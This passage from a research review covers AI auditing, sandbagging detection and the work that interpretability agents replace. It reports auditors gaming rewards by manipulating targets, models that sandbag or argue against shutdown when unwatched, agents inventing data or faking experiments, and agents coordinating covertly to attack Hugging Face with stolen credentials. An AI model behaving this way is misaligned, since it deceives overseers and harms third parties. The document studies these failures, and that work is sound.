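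Repeated sampling helps because the attempts vary so much. For a neuron that fires on word fragments such as the "ab" in "stab", five labels scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08, and only the third described the fragments.

On 100 random neurons, the trained describer's labels scored 0.61 on average, while a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could see the scores and revise, but wrote only about three labels per neuron. The trained simulator may also have inflated the describer's scores, since the simulator had been trained on similar labels. With Llama 70B without this training as the simulator, the describer's lead was smaller, at 0.38 to 0.34.

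The untrained GPT-4o-mini needed about 150 labels to match 50 from the trained describer. Up to that point, training mainly reduced the number of samples needed, though the fitted curves suggest that the trained model can also reach a higher maximum score. Training the simulator may have mattered more, because a large prompted model would have been too expensive to use for scoring 25 labels per neuron. The whole procedure cost about $0.046 per neuron. Some gains needed no training. For example, labels improved when the prompt highlighted the activating words instead of listing a number after each one.

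### Two rewards that an auditor learned to exploit

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to conduct whole audits. The auditor investigates a target, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. They planted hidden behaviours through the targets' system prompts, so they didn't have to train a new model organism for each one.

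They first tried two simple rewards. One was a score, derived from Petri, for how concerning an ordinary production model's behaviour looked. The other was a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established. With the Petri score, it either learned to pressure targets into confessing or failed outright. With the yes-or-no reward, it became aggressive and manipulative.

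The Petri score could reward an alarming conversation even when the target had no fault. The yes-or-no reward was at least based on a known answer, but it presumably depended too little on how the auditor had reached its conclusion.

Rosu and Wang then switched to pairwise rewards, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and rewards the better one. This was harder to exploit. But if every target has a planted behaviour, an auditor can learn to always report one, so Rosu and Wang also included targets without any, which they found necessary to keep false positives low. In the best version, these targets made up half of each training batch.

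After three passes through the training data, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger, frozen Opus 4.6. Haiku scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about the same as Opus's 13.1, although the researchers hadn't optimized for realism separately. The two models tied on the composite of these measures.

The training also changed Haiku's auditing strategy. Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that the best auditor had settled on controlled experiments, in which it varied the framing and scenario and compared the target's answers instead of pushing for a confession. These skills carried over to AuditBench, where the behaviours are in the targets' weights and the auditor ran in different software, Claude Code.

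### What it is worth to match a larger model

Rosu and Wang's result is a saving. Training brought a small model up to the level of a larger frozen one, so a developer who could afford Opus 4.6 could have had audits of similar quality without designing a reward or risking an auditor that cheats. If training costs C, and one session costs $c_L$ with the large model and $c_S$ with the small one, training pays for itself after

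$$n = \frac{C}{c_L - c_S}$$

sessions. Suppose that training costs $50,000 and a session costs $5 with the large model and $1 with the small one. The break-even point is then 12,500 sessions. At 2,300 sessions per model, the size of Anthropic's standard behavioural audit, the developer would recover the cost while auditing a sixth model.

The trained auditor also has to stay competitive for that long. By October, an auditing team could have switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 just by changing a setting.

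Haiku scored 4.7 points higher than Opus on audit quality, which is some evidence that training can improve audits as well as cut costs. But only Haiku had been trained on this kind of exercise. A better test of whether training is necessary would train the strongest available model and compare it with a copy without that training that has good instructions and tools.

Training can also let an interpreter read inputs that an ordinary language model can't interpret. Activation oracles are trained to read activations, while the interpreters in *LoRAcles* are trained to read the weights of a LoRA adapter and answer questions about what the adapter learned. *LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench. A stronger frozen model wouldn't be a direct substitute for these interpreters, because it hasn't been trained to read activations or weights.

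### Revealing a behaviour or teaching it

If an auditor trains the target, bad behaviour afterwards doesn't show that the model tended to behave that way before, because almost any model will lie or insult users after training on enough examples of lying or insults.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, deal with this by restricting how much the model can learn. They fine-tune it on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters, usually between 3% and 25% of a LoRA adapter. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less change to show it everywhere. If e is the judge's score for the behaviour after training, the measure is

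$$R = \frac{e(\text{training a fraction } p)}{e(\text{training all the parameters})} .$$

If the suspect model scores 60 after limited training and 80 after full training, the ratio R is 0.75. A control model that scores 8 and 80 has an R of 0.10. Both models can learn the behaviour, but only the suspect reaches most of its full-training score after limited training.

For a controlled test, the researchers trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their answers. For example, one left tasks unfinished and another argued against its own shutdown. Five control models always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks, each run 100 times per model, couldn't separate the two groups. Limited training at 5% of parameters separated all five pairs. When the researchers dropped the controls and compared the five behaviours within each model, the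 method identified the right behaviour in every model except the one that left tasks unfinished.

Kane and colleagues then screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the 7 that clearly showed their planted behaviour when given a suitable prompt. The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviour. For a model that invents citations, for instance, the examples added a wrong author to a real reference. The result doesn't cover the six excluded models, whose behaviour was harder to bring out, such as the one that flatters users.

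The clearest comparison with a frozen method comes from the test on a behaviour that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. But other researchers had already found the false claims with a large automated search over prompts, which found no prompts that triggered the other two behaviours. The search didn't train the target, and it also produced prompts that trigger the false claims, which limited training can't do.

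Limited training also requires examples of the behaviour in advance, so an auditor can use it to test a suspicion but not to come up with one. Kane and colleagues didn't establish the method's rates of false positives or false negatives, which an auditor would need before testing a long list of suspicions. They also didn't compare it with other tools in a realistic audit. In their ten attacks, they mostly tried to get the models to explain their own habits. An auditing agent could instead have told the target that nobody would review its answers and then given it a task, the situation the researchers had trained it to respond to.

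### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. A sandbagging model could appear to lack dangerous skills that it has. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared three benign models and two that underperformed on some tests, and a blue team had to tell them apart. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms.

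The blue team first had 160 person-hours without training the models, then 80 more in which it could fine-tune them. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

| Model | True type | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
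| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team therefore got one model right before training and two after, whereas tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. At first it relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and it named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Deception probes gave higher readings on Cedar, but the team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them. The probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as Baobab's overuse of double negatives.

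The most useful training used a single correct answer to one test question. After this training, Cedar's scores rose strongly on several tests, and the team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score on that test rose by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tests had not changed that score.

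But benign models can improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test after seeing one example, so the blue team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants to measure a model's capability can train it on a correct example and test it again, without determining why the earlier score was low.

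No method in the study that left the model's weights fixed recovered the hidden ability as well as training did. Prompting was unreliable, and later work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found suspicious features but no dependable way to recover the ability. This is stronger evidence for training than the count of correct verdicts. However, the red team had directly trained the model to underperform unless given a password, and training might work less well on a model that sandbags to serve its own goals. Training also requires a correct answer, which nobody may have for an open research problem.

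A frozen auditor can do much better when the target doesn't conceal its misconduct, as with the overt saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' work. In the sandbagging game, by contrast, the red team set out to defeat the blue team's methods.

### Training the target to report on itself

Another approach is to make the target more likely to confess. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them the model answers a factual question wrongly and admits it when asked, and in the other half it answers correctly and says so. They then gave the fine-tuned model tasks with a second objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep that objective secret.

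Questioning the trained model to find out whether it had a secret objective gave an F1 score of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The original model denied having one every time, so its F1 score was 0, and putting a confession into an earlier turn of the conversation didn't help. However, the secret objectives were in the prompt, where anyone with access could have read them. Li and colleagues didn't show that the same training would expose an objective the model had learned during its own training.

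Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) address that harder case in *Introspection Adapters*. They made about 680 models with known behaviours from a common base model, then trained one LoRA adapter across many of them so that each would describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model from the same base and ask about unusual habits. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

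That lead over untrained tools may not hold up, since scaffolded text completion reached 58.0% in Sheshadri and colleagues' corrected results. The figures appear to come from different versions of the targets, so we can't tell from them which tool is better, but the adapter takes far more resources to prepare.

It also produces many false positives. On a model with no planted behaviour, it tends to make one up from its training examples. On the two sandbagging models from the game above, 33.0% of its reports mentioned some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of its reports on AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. It couldn't identify when the two models sandbagged. On a Llama version of the reward-model organism, it uncovered 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the aim that connected them. *Split Personality Training*, which adds an adapter that reviews the target's answers from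 an honest persona, reports 96% accuracy on a model of the same kind.

Shenoy and colleagues suspect that their adapter mostly draws out knowledge the model already has, because even a single steering vector works reasonably well. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a poster from August 2026, tested this idea without training anything, by steering the models with published directions for various roles. The direction for "spy" matched, and sometimes beat, the adapter's detection rate. The test was small and used models like those used to develop the adapter, not AuditBench, and the adapter may still make fewer false claims. The poster also reports that prefilled text could make the adapter misreport nearly every time.

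### What can take the place of training

Kissane and colleagues found that supplying a frozen auditor with resources from real deployments can greatly improve it. They measured realism by showing a judge one audit and one real conversation and asking which was real. But in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the resources alone left the share of audits that fooled the judge near zero. Rewriting the instructions raised the share to 15.0%, and then adding the resources raised it to 19.3%.

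These numbers can't be compared directly with Rosu and Wang's 14.0 because the scenarios differ, but they show that a fair comparison would have to give the frozen auditor good material too. The stronger model, Opus 4.5, also produced more realistic audits than Haiku 4.5, with or without the extra material.

Pooling many runs, as Anthropic did with its investigator, produced a larger gain than many of those from training, but it requires more computation on every audit. The evidence for memory is weaker. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent wrote better labels once it could save its observations, but it was labelling single features, and they did not compare it with a trained agent. In CHIVE, a stronger frozen model predicted Qwen's behaviour about as well as versions of Qwen trained for the task.

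The case for training is strongest when the auditor needs to recover an ability that the target hides, or to read activations or weights that an ordinary model can't interpret. A stronger frozen model with good tools may plan and conduct an audit by conversation as well as a trained one, though each session costs more.

An agent barred from training any language model couldn't carry out any of these steps. If the rule covered only training successors, the agent could still fine-tune a copy of the target and discard the copy after the test. Self-report training is harder to confine to a test copy, because to question the model in use, a developer would have to deploy the trained version, which has also practised giving wrong answers.

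## How much human work has been replaced

Language models can replace human work in four senses. People may have stopped doing a task because a model does it. A model may do a task on a scale that people never attempted, which adds output without replacing anyone's work. People may still lead a task but spend fewer hours on it. Employers may need fewer staff. The evidence is good for new output, rough for hours saved, and limited to scattered examples for tasks that people have given up. The effect on jobs is the hardest to assess because the studies measure tasks and hours, not staff numbers.

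### The price of labelling a dictionary

At the prices given earlier, labelling a Gemma 2 dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $6,400 to $27,900 with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, or about $98 with the cheapest version of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three interpretability researchers on a related job, deciding whether automated labels fitted a feature. The researchers, who were paid $70 an hour, used the team's software for finding faults in such labels on a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of the same size. They took between 0.75 and 0.93 minutes per feature on average. One author later judged 233 features more carefully in about eight hours, or roughly two minutes each, with written reasons from Claude Opus 4.8 to consult.

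In both cases a model had already written the labels. Someone who writes a label from scratch also has to find a pattern in the examples and test it on new text. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that this takes ten minutes.

| Human task | Minutes per feature | Hours for 16,384 features | Cost at $70 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking labels, fastest expert | 0.75 | 205 | $14,300 |
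| Checking labels, slowest expert | 0.93 | 254 | $17,800 |
| Checking labels more carefully | 2.06 | 563 | $39,400 |
| Writing a label (assumed time) | 10 | 2,731 | $191,000 |

If the assumption is roughly right, the agent writes labels for a small fraction of what an expert would cost. But having experts check every label would cost about as much as having the agent write them, which would cancel much of the saving.

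The prices also aren't evidence that the agent's labels are as good as an expert's. The experts scored lower than the agent in the comparison on 27 features, but the scoring method penalized careful labels.

### Labels that nobody would have written

Researchers who inspect features by hand usually look at about a hundred, according to Kim and colleagues, and before automation nobody spent 2,731 hours on a dictionary. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of its authors together examined 30 random features from each SAE. They looked at the 20 passages that activated each feature most, some weaker examples and the feature's approximate effect on the output, then decided whether the feature had a clear explanation. They were estimating what share of the features were interpretable, so a sample was enough.

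Suppose a team would otherwise have labelled 100 features by hand. At ten minutes each, the agent saves the team about 17 hours. The other 16,284 labels, more than 99% of the total, are new output and replaced no human work. The same is true of OpenAI's 307,200 neuron explanations, because nobody was going to write them by hand, which would have taken one person about 28 years of full-time work at the same rate.

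Because the output is new, the $191,000 in the table is not money that anyone saved. New output can still be valuable. Mechanist found its feature for protein helices by searching the labels of a whole dictionary, and it would have had almost no chance of finding it with labels for only a hundred features.

Smaller projects are harder to classify. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to label and score 540 features for about $50, of which $45 went on scoring. At ten minutes per feature, one person could have labelled them in 90 hours. The model may have replaced two weeks of human work, or the researchers might have labelled only a sample if they had had to do it themselves.

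People still rate some features by hand, although automated scores now do much of this work. Liu and Han had annotators label 150 components in 2026. For *From Input to Output*, two researchers rated 40 features without seeing the automated scores, to test whether a judge model's verdicts could be trusted. They agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions 95.0% and 92.5% of the time. The judge model rated the rest of the features. None of these studies tracks how many research groups have stopped labelling by hand.

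In auditing, an agent can hold thousands of conversations that people would otherwise have had to write, but in the saboteur test a person still spent two hours reading before reaching a verdict. Agents also haven't matched the human audit teams on the reward-model game, where three of the four teams succeeded.

### Hours saved on work that people still lead

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an estimate of hours saved in February 2026. It used 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, which seven members of its technical staff had produced in January. For each person and day, the analysis calculated

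$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated hours without AI}}{\text{hours spent with AI}} .$$

METR measured the hours each person spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. GPT-5 then read condensed transcripts and estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful results. The ratio of estimated hours to hours spent with AI ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across people.

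METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on how much more productive the staff became. GPT-5 probably overestimated the time people would have needed. In a check against 34 human estimates, it usually gave the higher figure, and the two typically differed by up to a factor of two or three. Several staff members also estimated their own time savings for a few days, and every estimate was lower than the calculated one.

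People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight code changes and judged that such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. Suppose someone spends 10 hours with AI on tasks that would have taken 40 hours without it. This appears to save 30 hours, a speedup factor of 4. If the person would never have done 47% of that 40 hours of work, AI replaced only about 21 hours of it, so the saving is 11 hours and the factor is 2.1. The other 19 hours of work are new output, as are most feature labels.

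The factor covers only the part of the day spent with Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours, so the overall factor is 20/8 = 2.5.

The person with the highest time-savings factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Running several agents may therefore save more time, but METR couldn't establish this from seven people. The extra tasks may also have been less important.

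Because speed and usefulness can differ in this way, METR (2026) asked about value instead of speed in a later survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that wouldn't have been worth days of work by hand. The answers are the workers' own estimates. Neither study was specific to interpretability, so they can only suggest what the savings might be there.

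### What interpretability researchers say about their own work

Researchers who use agents for interpretability describe large changes in how they spend their time but haven't measured the hours. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *You and Your Research Agent* that all of its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily. Goodfire built an agent, Scribe, that runs experiments in a computational notebook, where it can load a large model once and then try one step after another.

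In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe the DNA model Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of a bacterium, and told it to find interesting features. Scribe found one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that makes proteins. Goodfire's researchers and their collaborators had already reported this feature. In another test, Scribe steered an image generator using the difference between the generator's activations for smiling and frowning faces.

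A researcher would otherwise have done these tasks by hand, so they are better examples of replacement than a dictionary full of labels. But someone then has to decide whether the results are right, because experiments often have no equivalent of the tests that usually come with software and that an agent can run. Goodfire found that its agents tended to be too optimistic. The agents' errors included inventing data when a bug blocked the real experiment, describing an F1 score of 0.5 as a meaningful signal, and accepting a suspicious accuracy of 100% instead of looking for a mistake.

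Goodfire's staff now spend more of their time planning, writing down decisions, supervising agents and reviewing results. They consider human checking the main limit on how many experiments agents can usefully run. A second agent that reviews the first one's work catches some errors. Unchecked experiments do less damage than unchecked code, because researchers can work on related questions before reviewing the results.

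*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes the same change from a university group. General coding agents could already run interpretability experiments when told to, and the hard part had become reviewing and trusting them. In one case, an agent claimed to have switched off components to test their effect, but its code contained no such experiment. In another, the supposed validation of a circuit only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list.

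Tan's group is building an agent to do the reviewing. It checks whether the code follows the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding holds in new cases. The agent could reduce the human work, but someone would first have to show that it is reliable, and the group doesn't yet know how.

### Open questions and questions with a score

If agents could carry out whole research projects, they would replace far more than the coding. In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether they can in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

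The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both of the papers they wrote, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial data sets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and found many of the faults that the researchers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments.

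Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, so the cause wasn't just one model or its software. Stronger models have come out since.

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes such a case from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small language models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

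Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. Still, the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each in model use, compared with the study's rate of $150 an hour for a researcher. A team of five agents could run for the full 48 hours for about $960, not counting the chips, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

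Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results. People had still chosen the faults and benchmarks, work that Kirgis and colleagues left to their agents.

This kind of research changes the weights of language models, so an agent that isn't allowed to train any language model couldn't do it. It is also unclear whether the result would carry over to interpretability. Interpretability labels are scored too, but Parkhamchuk and Payne raised their labels' scores using a script that did no investigation. An agent that raises scores well can save a lot of human work only if a higher score means a better explanation.

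### Calibrating judges

When judge models grade the results, people have to check the judges. In the natural language autoencoder study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand to check whether a judge could recognize references to being tested. The judge agreed with them on 97%. The study also used 22 hand-graded audit reports to check another judge.

This is a small amount of work compared with what the judges then do. With 50 descriptions per transcript, four transcripts already contain more than the authors graded. But a few errors can matter a great deal, because a single flagged description was enough to flag the whole transcript. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, the share of innocent transcripts it flagged would be about

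$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 40\% .$$

A sample of 186 is too small to rule out an error rate of 1%. The low rate of flags on ordinary coding sessions is better evidence that the judge was accurate enough.

*DECODE* tested another way to extend a small number of human judgements to more features. Each expert gave a final verdict on 85 to 106 features, and a classifier trained on the expert's choices sorted the rest into five categories, such as well explained or too noisy to explain. Kim and colleagues compared the results with the author's more careful judgements of 233 features, using the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

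| Source of the verdicts | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores alone | 0.36 |
| Experts' own verdicts | 0.60–0.65 |
| Classifier trained on one expert's verdicts | 0.23–0.29 |

The experts' judgement was clearly useful, but the classifier extended it poorly. The classifier might have done better on ordinary features, because the software had deliberately shown the experts many ambiguous ones. The comparison also depends on one author's opinion, since nobody knows the correct verdicts.

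Anyone who relied on the automated scores would have accepted labels for many noisy features, which have no clear meaning. The scores classed 58% of these features as well explained and only 10% as noisy. The complete verdicts from each expert's session, including the classifier's, classed 67% to 87% of them as noisy.

### Sorting false alarms

Automated monitoring of models creates new work, because people have to review what it flags. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had several models look for misconduct in transcripts that people had already labelled. When the models wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging. Catching more misconduct also meant more false alarms.

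The amount of human review an auditing agent creates depends on how rare the misconduct is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An agent that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 80 real cases and 495 false ones, so only 14% of the flagged transcripts would contain sandbagging. If a person needs ten minutes per transcript, checking the 575 flagged ones would take 96 hours, including 83 hours on false alarms. Reading all 10,000 would take 1,667 hours.

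The auditor saved a company 1,571 hours only if the company would otherwise have read every transcript. A company that would have read none spent 96 more hours on the work and found 80 cases it would have missed.

Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors much more useful for estimating how common misconduct is than for finding every case. An estimate requires less reading, because it can allow for the false alarms. If f is the share of transcripts flagged, t the share of real cases caught and e the share of innocent ones flagged, the true rate is

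$$\pi = \frac{f - e}{t - e} .$$

In the example, this gives (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1%, without anyone reading a flagged transcript. But the estimate is very sensitive to e. If the auditor's real false-alarm rate were 6% and the company assumed 5%, the estimate would be 2.3%. People therefore still have to label enough transcripts to measure e accurately, and repeat this when the auditor or the transcripts change.

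Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to grade the transcripts under the original instructions, though Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have prevented the refusals.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case where people could not have done the reading themselves. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI finding out how this happened.

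The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Semafor, the transcripts alone contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. If a novel takes ten hours to read, reading the transcripts would take 100,000 hours. The investigators instead had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarize the material, using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided. At $70 an hour, that sum would have paid people to read for about 5,700 hours, enough to cover roughly 6% of the transcripts.

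METR acknowledges that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. Most of the AI's reading was therefore additional work, like labeling a whole dictionary, and didn't replace readers METR would otherwise have hired.

The investigators still had a lot to check. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to point out the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two data sets that it had made up. The investigators tried to check samples by hand, but a message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without the pages around it, so they had to accept much of what the agents reported.

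Some of the errors were systematic, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, and such checks are little help if both agents make the same mistake.

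The investigators also couldn't rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, and about 5% of the agents ran on it. The investigators found no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

The investigators had better ways of checking particular results. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, which let the investigators test their method for reconstructing the rest. They also took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. This showed that few of the agents involved were missing from their data. Such checks take little time, but a person has to think of them and know what result to expect.

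METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But there was so much material that the realistic alternative to using the agents was to leave most of it unread.

### Jobs

These figures can't be converted into a number of jobs, because none of the sources counts interpretability staff or vacancies before or after agents came into use. METR's time savings come from seven people who were still employed. Goodfire describes a change in its researchers' work but no reduction in their number. The *DECODE* study paid experts to check labels that a model had written.

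The hours saved could reduce or increase employment. If a team needs a fixed number of experiments, it needs fewer people when the work goes faster. If it has far more questions than it can investigate, faster experiments may give it a reason to hire more people to choose the questions and check the answers. The practitioners' accounts fit the second case better, since they describe results waiting for review. But these accounts come from people who build the agents, and they date from a time when the field was still getting used to them.

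The effect may also differ between junior and senior staff. Writing labels, running standard experiments and reading transcripts are good tasks for a beginner, while judging whether a surprising result is a bug takes experience. If agents take over most of the beginner tasks, a laboratory could keep the same number of staff but have fewer places for beginners. Testing this would require counting staff and job advertisements by level of experience over several years.
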